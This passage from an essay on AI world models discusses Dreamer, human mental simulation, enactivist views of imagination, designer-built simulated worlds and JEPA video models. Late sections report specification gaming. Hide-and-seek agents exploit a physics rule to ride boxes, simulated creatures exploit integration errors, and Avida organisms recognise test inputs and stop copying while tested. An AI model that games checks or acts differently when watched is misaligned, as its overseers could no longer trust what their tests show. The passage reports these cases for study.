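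Richens and colleagues conclude that engineers have less reason to avoid learning world models, because a general agent needs one. But the result can also support relying on model-free training, if that training produces a world model anyway. The choice then depends on practical matters, such as how much experience each method needs.

The theorem assumes that the agent can freely observe the whole world at every step. Observation alone still doesn't tell the agent how often the button opens the door, and under these assumptions an agent can't reliably achieve distant goals without knowing that. The "no representation" claim therefore fails for general intelligence, unless "representation" means only an explicit one. It still holds for Genghis and Herbert, because they had no distant goals.

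### Correction by the world

Brooks's slogan also required the robot to sense the world "often enough", and this condition has held up better. Every successful agent described here observes its environment repeatedly. Dreamer's posterior corrects its summary at each step, and its imagined sequences start from real observations. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) trains a policy for the Atari game Boxing on imagined matches, but the policy receives a new image of the real match before each decision.

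An agent needs to correct its world model as well as its estimate of the current state. Wu and colleagues trained one of their robot arms after sunset to keep the light constant. When the sun rose, strong light fell across the scene and the arm's performance collapsed. The arm continued learning, and in about five hours it had recovered and surpassed its earlier performance. With a fixed model, it would presumably have kept failing in daylight.

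Dreamer 4 is the hardest case for the view that models need constant correction, because its model never changed after training and its policy still worked in the real game. But Minecraft's rules don't change, and the model learned from recordings of people playing the real game for 2,541 hours. The policy also saw the actual screen as it played. Hafner and colleagues list small amounts of "corrective online data" as a promising direction.

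Richens and colleagues reach a similar view from theory. They conclude that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, as in much of the real world, an agent can't be sure of reaching distant goals without some learning on the spot, and that how fast it can interact with its surroundings limits that learning. A computer can run thousands of Dreamer's imagined steps at a time, but the arm still needed five hours of experience in daylight.

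## Imagination in these agents compared with human mental simulation

Dreamer's world model does much the same job as the emulator in Grush's theory of the brain. Each takes in a copy of every action, predicts what will follow, and corrects the prediction when real signals arrive. Each can also run without these signals, which Grush calls imagery and Hafner and colleagues call imagination. If Grush is right about how people think, one could argue that Dreamer thinks in the same way, which would answer much of the embodiment objection.

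| | Emulator in the brain | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The next state of the body and its surroundings, and the sensations to expect | The next value of a compressed code for images, the reward, and whether the episode continues |
| How the senses correct it | The brain applies a fraction of the mismatch, which depends on how reliable the senses are | A trained network combines the new image with a summary of the past |
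| When it runs without the senses | Whenever a person imagines something, including in the middle of a task | During training, in short sequences that start from recorded moments |
| What it is for | Steering fast movements, perceiving, imagining and planning | Keeping track of the situation and training the policy |

Dreamer and Grush's emulator are most alike in how they use sensory input. In Grush's model, the Kalman gain sets how far new input changes the estimate of the current state. Dreamer has no single number for this, but its posterior network learns from experience how much weight to give a new image. When Dreamer imagines, it samples from the prior alone, which is equivalent to setting Grush's gain to zero.

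Dreamer and Grush's emulator differ more in what they predict. The emulator's components match features of the arm. It "measures" its own estimate, as the senses measure the real arm, and so produces a mock sensation. Dreamer's code consists of whatever numbers made prediction and reconstruction easier, and its policy takes them directly as input. Researchers can turn the code back into pictures, but the policy doesn't use the pictures when it practises. Dreamer's imagining is therefore closer to what Grush calls amodal imagery, which isn't tied to any one sense.

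Human mental simulation and Dreamer's imagination also serve different purposes. Someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door can imagine turning it before lifting it. Dreamer uses imagined sequences only to update its policy's weights during training, not to work out what to do in its current situation.

People seem to do both. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, studied replay, the brain's rapid reactivation of a sequence from past experience. Before a choice, people replayed possible paths more when planning was more useful. After seeing the result, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which may help to preserve the memory of them. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, people had to combine what they had learned about where a first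 choice led with what they learned later about changed rewards there. Combining the two is close to what Sutton's Dyna does with its table, although the brain scans were too slow to show whether people replayed the steps in order.

### A network that learns when to think

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent that does imagine while deciding. It navigates a maze of 4 by 4 squares, where a player who leaves by one edge reappears at the opposite one. Each 20-second round has its own walls and hidden goal. Each time players find the goal, they earn a reward and move to a random square, from which they can return to it. The researchers recruited 94 people to play 40 rounds online.

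The agent is a network of 100 recurrent units. At each step it can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds of the round, or perform a rollout, an imagined run of up to eight moves, which takes 120. In a rollout, the agent samples moves from its own policy while its internal model predicts where they lead. The imagined moves, and whether they reached the predicted goal, then become part of the network's next input. A rollout is worthwhile if it saves more than $120/400 = 0.3$ of a move on average. The agent learned when to use rollouts over eight million training rounds, without being told. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so a rollout could change its next move but not its long-term skills.

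The trained agents chose a rollout at about 30 per cent of their steps, mostly at the start of a trial and far from the goal, where people also paused longest. Agents forced to do extra rollouts took shorter routes back to the goal. The benefit was much smaller if the results of the rollouts never reached the network, so most of it came from the imagined moves and not from extra computing time. Forbidding rollouts or shuffling their timing reduced the rewards the agents collected.

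A person's thinking time correlated only weakly (0.186) with the agent's probability of choosing a rollout in the same position. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time (0.272), and when the researchers controlled for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.070. The agent offers a good explanation of why people think longer about longer routes, but it predicts little else about when they pause. The people also understood the task from written instructions.

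Jensen and colleagues then reanalysed recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, in rats that had to keep returning to a "home" location in a maze. The walls and the home location changed between sessions. While a rat stood still, its neurons sometimes fired in sequences, called replays, that traced a path. Over 37 sessions, replays crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home location more often. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, the rat was more likely to set off in the replay's initial direction. Later replays in the same pause were more likely to reach home than the first.

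The agent showed all of these patterns, but the researchers had designed its rollouts to trace paths and to happen only when the agent is still, so some of the resemblance to replays was built in. The effect of a successful replay on the next move is better evidence because they did not build it in. But nobody can read a rat's policy directly, so researchers can't rule out that the rat was already inclined to go that way before the replay.

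Having a world model does not automatically make an agent good at deciding when to imagine. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines agents that can call on a separate world model and finds that they fail to use it for foresight.

### Tracking a ball behind a screen

Jensen and colleagues used paths through a maze to infer what the rats were simulating. In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025) looked for a simulation that unfolds moment by moment. Monkeys used a joystick to move a paddle and intercept a ball that disappeared behind a screen partway through its flight and sometimes bounced off a wall. The researchers recorded 1,889 neurons in a frontal region involved in timing.

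The researchers could read the ball's position from the neurons' combined activity about as well when the ball was hidden as when it was visible. The correlation with the true position was 0.97 horizontally and 0.83 vertically. The vertical figure is more informative, because the ball's horizontal position is closely tied to the time elapsed. The correlation remained above 0.6 after the researchers controlled for the monkeys' eye and hand movements, which often followed the hidden ball and could have accounted for the neurons' activity. Artificial networks trained to simulate the hidden ball also resembled the neurons more closely than networks without that training.

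This is better evidence for a model of the outside world than the timing of imagined movements is, because the ball's path doesn't depend on what the monkey does. It would be hard to explain if imagining were only suppressed action. Hesslow could reply that the brain also learns which perceptions follow one another.

### Predicting what will fall

Recent comparisons of people and learned models mostly concern video models, which learned largely by watching. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests whether a viewer can tell physically possible events from impossible ones. The majority answer among human viewers was right more than 90 per cent of the time. The best predictive model was Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of a video in a compressed code. It scored below 60 per cent.

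On another test, V-JEPA 2 did about as well as people. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, used 1,200 short videos of simulated objects and asked whether two of the objects would touch. The model was right 73.2 per cent of the time and people 74.2 per cent, but their majority verdicts differed on 26.4 per cent of the videos. When the people were split into two halves, the halves differed on only 4.8 per cent. If the model's mistakes had been unrelated to people's, the model and people would have disagreed on about 39 per cent, so they do find some of the same videos hard. People did better by 10.5 percentage points on falling dominoes, and the model did better by 11.8 points on objects linked together.

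Li and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on regularities in the visible scene than on simulating what comes next. They admit that their method can't settle this, because they trained a small classifier on top of the frozen model, and the model might contain a simulation that the classifier doesn't use.

People and models also differ in open-ended predictions. Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, showed 15 people a single frame of an object at the moment of its release or its impact, and asked what would happen next. On average, 61 per cent of people predicted the first thing that actually happened after a release, and 47 per cent after an impact. The best model's video matched the predictions of 52 per cent of people after a release and 39 per cent after an impact. Some models made more basic errors. Released objects never fell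 in Cosmos-Predict-2.5's videos, and in Runway Gen-4.5's they usually fell, but after a median delay of 1.73 seconds.

A prediction is useful for planning only if it changes when the situation changes in a way that matters. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* gives the example of someone looking at a picture of a jump over water, who sees at once that the same jump would be a catastrophe without the water. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, tested 11 video models on pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes, such as a box just short of tipping off a table and one just past that point. The best model got both images right in 18.3 per cent of pairs, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers told it the outcome, it got 73.7 per cent right, so it could often depict the correct outcome but couldn't predict which one would happen.

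Human simulation also has limits. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) finds that people can probably move only one imagined object at a time. Harvard's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) reports that people could easily follow one ball after it vanished, but not two. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) finds that people mentally fill in the hollows of objects and so expect collisions too early. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) finds that people add a detail to their mental model only when the next step of the simulation needs it. Dreamer, by contrast, learns a code from which it can rebuild the whole image, and its computer can run thousands of imagined sequences at once. The resemblance to human thought is therefore stronger in the general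 scheme of predicting and correcting than in what the simulation contains.

### Whose body does the imagining

Critics from embodied cognition make a more basic objection, that human imagining reuses the systems for perceiving, moving and feeling. Better predictions wouldn't answer it. The glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* defines simulation as running such processes outside the context that normally triggers them. In *The Impact of Verb Speed on the Processing of Goal-Oriented Visual Scenes*, people looked at a blank screen while listening to sentences. Their gaze shifted in the direction the verb implied, even for "The amount is rising", where nothing literally moves. In *Amodal imagery in rostral premotor areas*, Hanakawa, Honda and Hallett (2004) reinterpreted their own earlier studies in light of Grush's theory and concluded that even imagery tied to no particular sense may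 depend on brain areas that help prepare movement.

An agent that imagines playing Doom has no muscles to hold still and no history of moving them. But Dreamer, like a person, reuses its equipment for acting when it imagines, which makes the objection less damaging. The same policy network chooses its real and imagined actions, and it learns its world model from its own past behaviour. When Wu and colleagues ran Dreamer on a four-legged robot, the imagined actions were commands for the robot's own motors. The objection applies more strongly to Dreamer 4, which learned from recordings of people playing.

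The glossary also includes bodily feelings among the processes that people rerun, but the agents simulate little of this kind beyond a predicted reward. If Dreamer were given the nutrient levels of Yoshida and colleagues' starving animal, it would learn to predict its own hunger. Enactivists would reply that it was only predicting a number, for the same reasons that they deny that the animal is really hungry.

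### Whether imagining needs content

Radical enactivists question the human side of the comparison, because they doubt that people's basic imagining involves an inner model that represents anything. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that a mental state has content only if it takes things to be a certain way, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. In their view, only people who have mastered public symbols such as language have such states, and even they do much of their thinking without them. On this account, if a dog looks for food where it last saw it, after someone has moved the food, the dog's behaviour doesn't fit its surroundings, but it has no false belief.

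Imagining is a hard case for radical enactivists, because the thing imagined may be absent or may not exist. In *Why Imagining Requires Content*, Roelofs sets out Foglia and Grush's 2011 argument from experiments on mental rotation. They hold that the best explanation of the results is that people turn an image of the shape in their minds, and that this image represents the shape because it is a model that stands in for it.

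Hutto and Myin grant that there is a model, but not that it represents. The model can guide behaviour because it corresponds to the shape, even if nothing in the person takes it to correspond. They compare it to someone who attends a function in a colleague's place, since attending doesn't make any true or false claim about the colleague. Hutto (2015) adds in *Overly enactive imagination?* that nobody can rule out contentless imagining on conceptual grounds alone.

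Roelofs replies that this explains how a person uses a model but not how the model comes to match its object and keeps matching it. Someone rotating a shape in their mind could easily let it shrink or bend, and something has to detect and correct such changes. If the stand-in at the function had an attendant who kept adjusting the stand-in's clothes to match the colleague's, there would be a standard of accuracy after all. Facchin's *Is radically enactive imagination really contentless?* reaches a similar conclusion. It takes conditions for content from the enactivists' own literature, such as being able to misrepresent a target and to operate in its absence, and argues that sensory images meet them. *In Defence of Radically Enactive Imagination* (2022) answers that Roelofs underestimates the resources radical enactivists have for describing basic imagining.

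Dreamer is a useful test case because how it is corrected is fully known. If Roelofs is right, training that shrinks the gap between prediction and image gives the model a standard of accuracy, and so content, even though Dreamer has no language. A radical enactivist could say that the gap is only a number that changes some weights, and that "error" is the researchers' description. But the same argument applies to the brain, where a mismatch could be called only a signal that changes some synapses. So, at least for basic imagining, the dispute over content gives no reason to treat people and Dreamer differently.

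Other enactivists focus less on the content of imagining than on its role in a person's life. *An enactivist approach to the imagination* (2013) argues that theories concerned only with representing states of affairs create an artificial gap between imagining and everyday engagement with the world. This objection is harder to answer in Dreamer's case, since Dreamer has little everyday life for its imagining to be continuous with.

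### Whether a shared algorithm makes an agent embodied

Grush's test for cognition is whether a system can switch between the real environment and a model of it. By this test, Dreamer and the agent built by Jensen and colleagues have a good claim to be cognitive. They are counterexamples to the view that only a living body could support this simple kind of off-line thought.

Similarities between these agents' imagination and human mental simulation are not evidence that the agents are embodied. Navigation systems use Kalman filters, and nobody infers from this that they have bodies like ours, even if the brain uses a Kalman filter too. Dreamer is a clearer example, because researchers have run much the same algorithm on Atari games and on a walking robot. If the algorithm made an agent embodied, the Atari player would be as embodied as the robot.

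Rafiee and Sutton name four things that AI should take from enactivism: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy and embodiment. A model that learns how an agent's actions change its observations is a step towards the second but supplies none of the others. The robot's predictions had to fit its own legs and a real floor, while the Atari player's had to fit a game. That difference comes from what the algorithm is connected to.

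## Designer-built worlds and the relevance objection, 2019 to 2026

An agent that learns to predict a game learns about a world that programmers made for it. Dreyfus complained that Winograd had settled in advance what mattered on SHRDLU's table, so the program's success there couldn't show that it could work out for itself what matters. Simulated worlds are now much larger than that table, and the agents in them learn by trial and error. The complaint still applies to many of these agents, though it is harder to see where.

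### What Crafter's designer decided

Danijar Hafner, who also created Dreamer, designed a survival game called Crafter to test reinforcement-learning agents, borrowing many of its rules from Minecraft. The player explores a map of 64 by 64 squares, different in every episode, and has to find food, water and shelter while zombies and skeletons attack (Hafner 2021, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*).

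| | What the designer fixed | What the agent has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Trees, stone, coal, iron, cows, lakes, lava and others, each with set effects | What each one looks like and where to find it |
| Senses | A small colour image of the nearest nine squares by seven, with health, food, water, rest and possessions shown below | How to read the image |
| Actions | 17, including a separate one for making each tool | When each action has an effect |
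| Goals | 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, each worth 1 the first time, and 0.1 for every health point gained or lost | In what order to pursue them |
| End of a run | Health reaches zero or 10,000 steps pass | How to stay alive |

An agent in Crafter has a lot to learn. To collect a diamond, it needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace, a table, wood, coal and iron, and it has to remember where it last saw a lake. But making a pickaxe is one of the 17 actions and earns a point, so the agent can succeed by learning when the action works. Someone stranded in a real forest would have to notice that a sharp stone and a stick could make a tool, and decide that a tool was worth the trouble.

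Hafner also chose how much staying alive counts toward the reward. The player has at most nine health points, and losing all of them lowers the reward by 0.9, which is less than the reward for one achievement. An agent with one achievement left therefore gets more reward if it dies collecting it than if it survives without it.

Hafner also tested agents that did not receive this reward and sought unfamiliar situations instead. They scored 2.1 and 2.0 per cent on a measure that combines success at all 22 achievements, compared with 1.6 per cent for random play and 10 per cent for the best rewarded agent. The methods date from 2021 and the agents had only a million steps of practice, so the result is limited evidence about how far curiosity could go. It does suggest that much of the rewarded agents' progress depended on the designer's list.

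Designers also help curious agents by leaving things out of simulated worlds. *Between world models and model worlds* (Mitrokhov, 2024) describes an experiment in ThreeDWorld, a simulator from MIT, Stanford and IBM, in which an agent received rewards for exploring a world with no falling leaves. In a real garden, a novelty-seeking agent could watch falling leaves forever without learning to predict them, so it would have to find out that they aren't worth watching.

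### Terrains that change with their walkers

A designer can also give up control of the surroundings and let them change as the agent improves. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) does this for a simulated walker with two legs, four motors and ten distance sensors, which has to cross an obstacle course from left to right. The program begins with one untrained walker on flat ground and then repeats three operations:

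1. It makes random changes to courses whose walkers are doing well. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and prefers unusual ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The researchers took three difficult courses from POET and trained new walkers directly on each, with five attempts per course. A score of 230 counts as solving a course, and POET's walkers had exceeded it on all three. The best scores from direct training were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers learned to go forward and then freeze in front of a dangerous obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling. Training on a sequence of steadily harder courses, from flat ground to the target, often worked for the easier targets but not for the hard ones. POET's walkers did better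 because they could learn skills on courses that nobody would have chosen as preparation.

The world was still small, because POET described every course by a few numbers for the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground, each with a maximum. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) report in *Enhanced POET* that the original program almost stopped producing new solvable challenges after about 20,000 rounds. In their version, a small neural network sets the height of the ground at each point and can grow more complex as the run continues. This version was still producing new challenges after 60,000 rounds.

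Wang and colleagues also changed how the program decides that a course is new. It now compares how the walkers rank on each course, whereas the original compared the numbers that described the obstacles. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first on a course with high stumps. If a new course puts the walkers in an unfamiliar order, the program counts it as a new kind of challenge. The designers therefore no longer have to say which features of the ground matter.

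The designers still decide what the ground is for. In this world a stump can be an obstacle of any height, but it can't be a seat or firewood, and no walker has a reason to go left. Wang and colleagues accept that the idea of obstacle courses "will succumb to its own finitude", whereas life on Earth has not. They attribute the limit on obstacle courses to the simplicity of the world and think the algorithm could continue without limit in a richer one.

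### Generated tasks

DeepMind's XLand varies the goals as well. By Mitrokhov's account, it automatically generates three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games, defines each game only by its rewards, does not state the rules directly, and keeps changing the surroundings. DeepMind showed that agents could learn skills there that carried over to other tasks. An agent that has to discover what is rewarded in each new game is closer to finding out what matters than a Crafter agent is, but the generator still determines what is rewarded.

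Other researchers have used a language model to choose the goals. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to propose its next task based on what it has and has already done, with a general instruction to seek novelty. The agent stores the skills it learns and uses feedback from the game to correct its mistakes. Researchers have also begun using language models to write the code for new environments, including the rewards.

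Voyager uses a language model to propose tasks, which replaces one designer's judgement with that of the many people whose writing trained the model. The model can propose things that nobody in the laboratory had thought of, but a critic will object that its sense of what is worth doing is borrowed. People borrow much of theirs too, as when children learn from others that exams and football matter. But children can also weigh what others say against their own hunger and boredom, and Voyager has no equivalent of these.

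### Box surfing and free energy

In a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI ran in MuJoCo, agents found possibilities that the designers had not intended. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an arena with walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can push objects and lock them in place. The hiders get a point at each step if no seeker can see any of them and lose one otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. The only other reward is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the arena. The hiders have a head start, during which the seekers can't move.

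At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million episodes later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected no new strategies after that.

By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the program applied an agent's movement force whether or not the agent was standing on the ground, so a seeker that gripped the box beneath it and moved would take the box along. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the project that the researchers "did not know our environment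 supported" some of these strategies.

Box surfing exploited a rule that the designers had written without foreseeing its consequences. Other agents exploit errors. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 stories of evolved programs that surprised the people who ran them, and several concern Karl Sims's virtual creatures. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which calculates each small step of motion from the position and speed at the start of the step. For a limb that swings like a weight on a spring, the method multiplies the limb's energy at every step by

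$$1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2$$

where $\omega$ is how fast it swings, in radians per second, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a limb with $\omega = 1$ gains about 1 per cent in a second. With $\omega = 10$, its energy nearly triples. Sims's swimmers learned to twitch small body parts rapidly and shot through the water on energy that came from nowhere.

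Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for small bodies. As a result, evolution produced robots of only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps, the simulator pushed them back out, and these pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. In another case, physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got a solution in which all the atoms were in the same place, because nothing in their model ruled it out.

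These cases refute a simple version of the micro-worlds argument, in which a simulated thing has only the significance its designer gave it. Designers choose the rules but can't foresee everything that follows from them, and nobody at OpenAI had decided that a box could be a vehicle. The seekers found a new use for an object, which is a larger discovery than the cue that the agents evolved for Beer's circle-catching task had found for distinguishing which objects to catch.

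The hide-and-seek agents developed their strategies in pursuit of a fixed aim. If a seeker wants anything, it wants the same thing at episode 380 million as at episode one, and box surfing is relevant only because it brings hiders into view. The researchers also tried rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in, and those agents pushed objects around without apparent purpose. The skills learned in hide-and-seek also transferred poorly. On tests of related abilities, agents that had learned the game did only somewhat better than agents that started from nothing, and OpenAI reports that they couldn't use their skill at moving objects in other settings without much more practice.

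### Engine blocks and coconuts

Some critics argue that programs cannot even discover new ways to reach a goal. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base this argument on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent with goals finds in its surroundings, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out.

An engine block is meant to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance, because they depend on the changing goals and abilities of whoever comes across it. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, because the features that make the block a good paperweight don't include the sharp corners that crack coconuts.

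They also argue that an algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and rules. It can combine these in a vast number of ways, but it can't find a use that was not already implicit in them. A simulated world contains nothing outside that stock, so the agent has nothing further to discover. Their example is Avida, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete. Its digital organisms can take up new foods, but only those that somebody made edible when setting up the simulation.

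Roli and colleagues extend the argument to robots in the real world. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block as a tool. The solution may take several coordinated steps, none of which alone brings the robot visibly closer to its goal. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck, unless someone had already programmed in what it needed to know.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, add an argument from regress. They distinguish a small world, where every problem is well defined, from the large world that organisms live in, where most are not. To solve a problem, a program needs a set of possible solutions to search. Choosing that set means deciding which features of the situation are relevant, which is another problem. If the program solves that by computation too, it needs another set to search, and so on.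 They conclude that picking out what is relevant comes before computation and can't consist entirely of it.

The regress would be a problem for a program that had to justify each choice of what to search. It is less of a problem for one that starts with some way of searching and improves it based on results, as POET does when it tries walkers on courses they were not trained for. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms manage in a broadly similar way, through an adaptive process in which strategies compete. They deny that an algorithm could fully capture this process, so the dispute still depends on whether organisms encounter possibilities that no program could.

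Here the hide-and-seek seekers pose a difficulty for Roli and colleagues. Riding a box takes several coordinated steps, and the seekers got no reward for any of them until hiders came into view. Nobody had written a rule that boxes could carry passengers. That possibility followed from general rules about force and contact, much as an engine block's uses as a paperweight and a nutcracker both follow from its weight, hardness and shape. One use doesn't entail the other, but an agent can discover both without that entailment if it can try things out or predict what would happen if it did.

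Roli and colleagues could object that the 380 million episodes, about 91 billion time steps, look a good deal like blind luck. But slowness would not show that a program can't find new uses. They could also say that box surfing was implicit in the simulator from the beginning. They make the same argument about chess programs in their paper, saying that these surprise people only because our ability to work out the consequences of rules is limited.

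### Whether physics fixes the possibilities too

If everything that follows from a simulator's rules counts as already there, the same seems true of everything that follows from the laws of physics. Those laws already allowed a crow to bend a wire into a hook. If the hook can still be the crow's discovery, then box surfing can be the seekers' discovery even though the simulator's rules allowed it.

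Jaeger and colleagues answer that physical laws make living things possible without determining what they will do. An organism is an arrangement of constraints, such as membranes and enzymes, that channel physical processes to keep the arrangement going. New constraints create new possibilities, and nobody could have listed evolution's possibilities before evolution produced them. The first feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm, and flight became a possible use for them only later.

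This is plausible as an account of why biologists can't list future adaptations. But the authors accept that physical processes have a space of possible configurations. Nobody can list in advance the functions that will turn up in that space, and the same is true of the simulator. MuJoCo's variables include positions, velocities and forces, but not "shelter" or "surfing", and the designers couldn't have listed the strategies that would appear. So the argument doesn't distinguish organisms from programs unless the physical world does something that no computation can even approximate. Jaeger and colleagues say that physical processes are rarely discrete or deterministic in the way algorithms are, but they don't show that a crow's success with a wire depends on this.

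Roli and colleagues weaken their own conclusion with a comparison to Gödel's theorem. Gödel proved that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but they remark that mathematicians rarely meet one that matters to them. If behaviour that no algorithm can capture were as rare, a program could lack it and still cope with nearly everything.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. A box in the hide-and-seek arena has a size, a position, a velocity and a lock, but it can't burn, rot, float or be sold, because the designers didn't include fire, decay, water or a market. A real box can do all of these things whether or not anyone thought of them. An agent trained only in the arena will therefore never learn that a box can be used as kindling, however long it trains. The arena contains less than the real world, and engineers can reduce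 this difference by building richer simulators, learning simulators from video, or putting the agent in the real world.

### Where animals get their concerns

Defenders of simulated agents can also point out that animals did not choose what matters to them. Evolution gave foxes an interest in rabbits, and a fox that tried to invent its own values from nothing would starve. If that interest can still be the fox's own, the fact that an engineer wrote a simulated agent's reward function is no reason to deny that the agent's concerns are its own.

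In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) instead argues, like the enactivists, that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. On this view, evolution refines an organism's concerns, but each organism has its own reason to have concerns. He still seemed to hold this view in July 2026, when he discussed judging which problems are relevant as a basic difference between organisms and AI in the Brain Inspired interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

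This is a better answer than the one about unlistable uses, but it is a different argument because it makes relevance depend on stakes. If nothing can be good or bad for an agent, nothing can be relevant to it, and new terrains or tasks won't help because the problem is in the agent. On this view, an agent could surf boxes or find ten uses for an engine block and still have no concerns. An agent whose network faded unless it fed itself might have some, even in a very simple simulator.

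Evolution in a computer is an intermediate case. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria had been using the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying until the test was over. When he varied the inputs, the organisms began sometimes skipping the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by comparing each organism with its ancestors as it ran.

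Nobody had given these organisms a score to maximise. Those that copied themselves spread and the rest disappeared, as in natural selection. Lehman and colleagues argue that such systems are instances of evolution, not simulations of it. The charge that a designer decided what counts as success doesn't fit these organisms, since Ofria was trying to prevent what they achieved. Roli and colleagues would still say that code which copies itself does not make itself in the way a cell does, because the computer does all the work. They would be right about the computer, but that objection concerns what keeps the organisms going rather than who decided what matters.

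## Video world models and the bet against language-model scaling, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena did not include fire, rot or water, so agents could not learn about them there. Video of the real world shows all three, and a program that learned from enough of it would not depend on a designer to choose what to include. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed that machines could learn to represent the world and act in it largely by watching.

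In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. He wanted agents that are intrinsically motivated and use a learned world model to plan over short and long periods. He has since left Meta to pursue these ideas, openly opposing the companies that build ever larger language models.

### Predicting a summary of the scene

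A program can learn from video by predicting the pixels in missing frames. In a clip of a ball bouncing in front of a tree on a windy day, the ball's path is fairly predictable, but nobody could say where each leaf will be in a second. The leaves take up more of the picture, so a program trained to get every pixel right is trained mostly on the part it can't predict. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5, a grey that never appears in the video, so the predicted leaves are blurred. Modern video generators avoid this blur by choosing one possible outcome at random, but they still have to draw all the leaves.

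LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers called a representation. Another, the predictor, uses the representation of what is visible to predict the representation of what is hidden. Because JEPA doesn't have to reconstruct the picture, the encoder can leave out details such as leaves while still representing objects such as a ball.

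The largest published test of the idea at Meta is a model that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Training removes patches from a clip $y$ to leave an incomplete clip $x$, and then minimises

$$\big\| P_\phi(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - E_{\bar\theta}(y) \big\|_1$$

Here $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $P_\phi$ is the predictor, and $\Delta$ gives the positions of the missing patches. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual representations of those patches.

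The networks could reduce the error to zero by giving every clip the same representation. Dreamer is less likely to do this because it must also reconstruct the image. V-JEPA 2 instead computes its targets with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slowly moving average of the first copy's weights. The prediction error never directly updates this second copy.

The survey *World Models* describes this kind of training as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. But predictability and relevance are different properties. The wallpaper in a building is more predictable than the smoke alarm, but the alarm matters far more to the people inside. JEPA lets a program find structure that no designer listed, but it selects that structure without regard to anyone's needs.

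### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

A program trained only by watching video may be able to predict what tends to happen next but not what its own actions would cause. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a remotely operated robot arm, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. The new predictor also receives the arm's action, as seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it is open. The researchers call the result V-JEPA 2-AC.

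The robot receives each task as a photograph of the finished state. The program samples 800 possible actions and predicts the representation that would follow each one. It keeps the actions whose predictions come closest to the representation of the photograph, samples new actions near them, and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes one move of up to about 13 centimetres, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again. Each move takes 16 seconds to plan.

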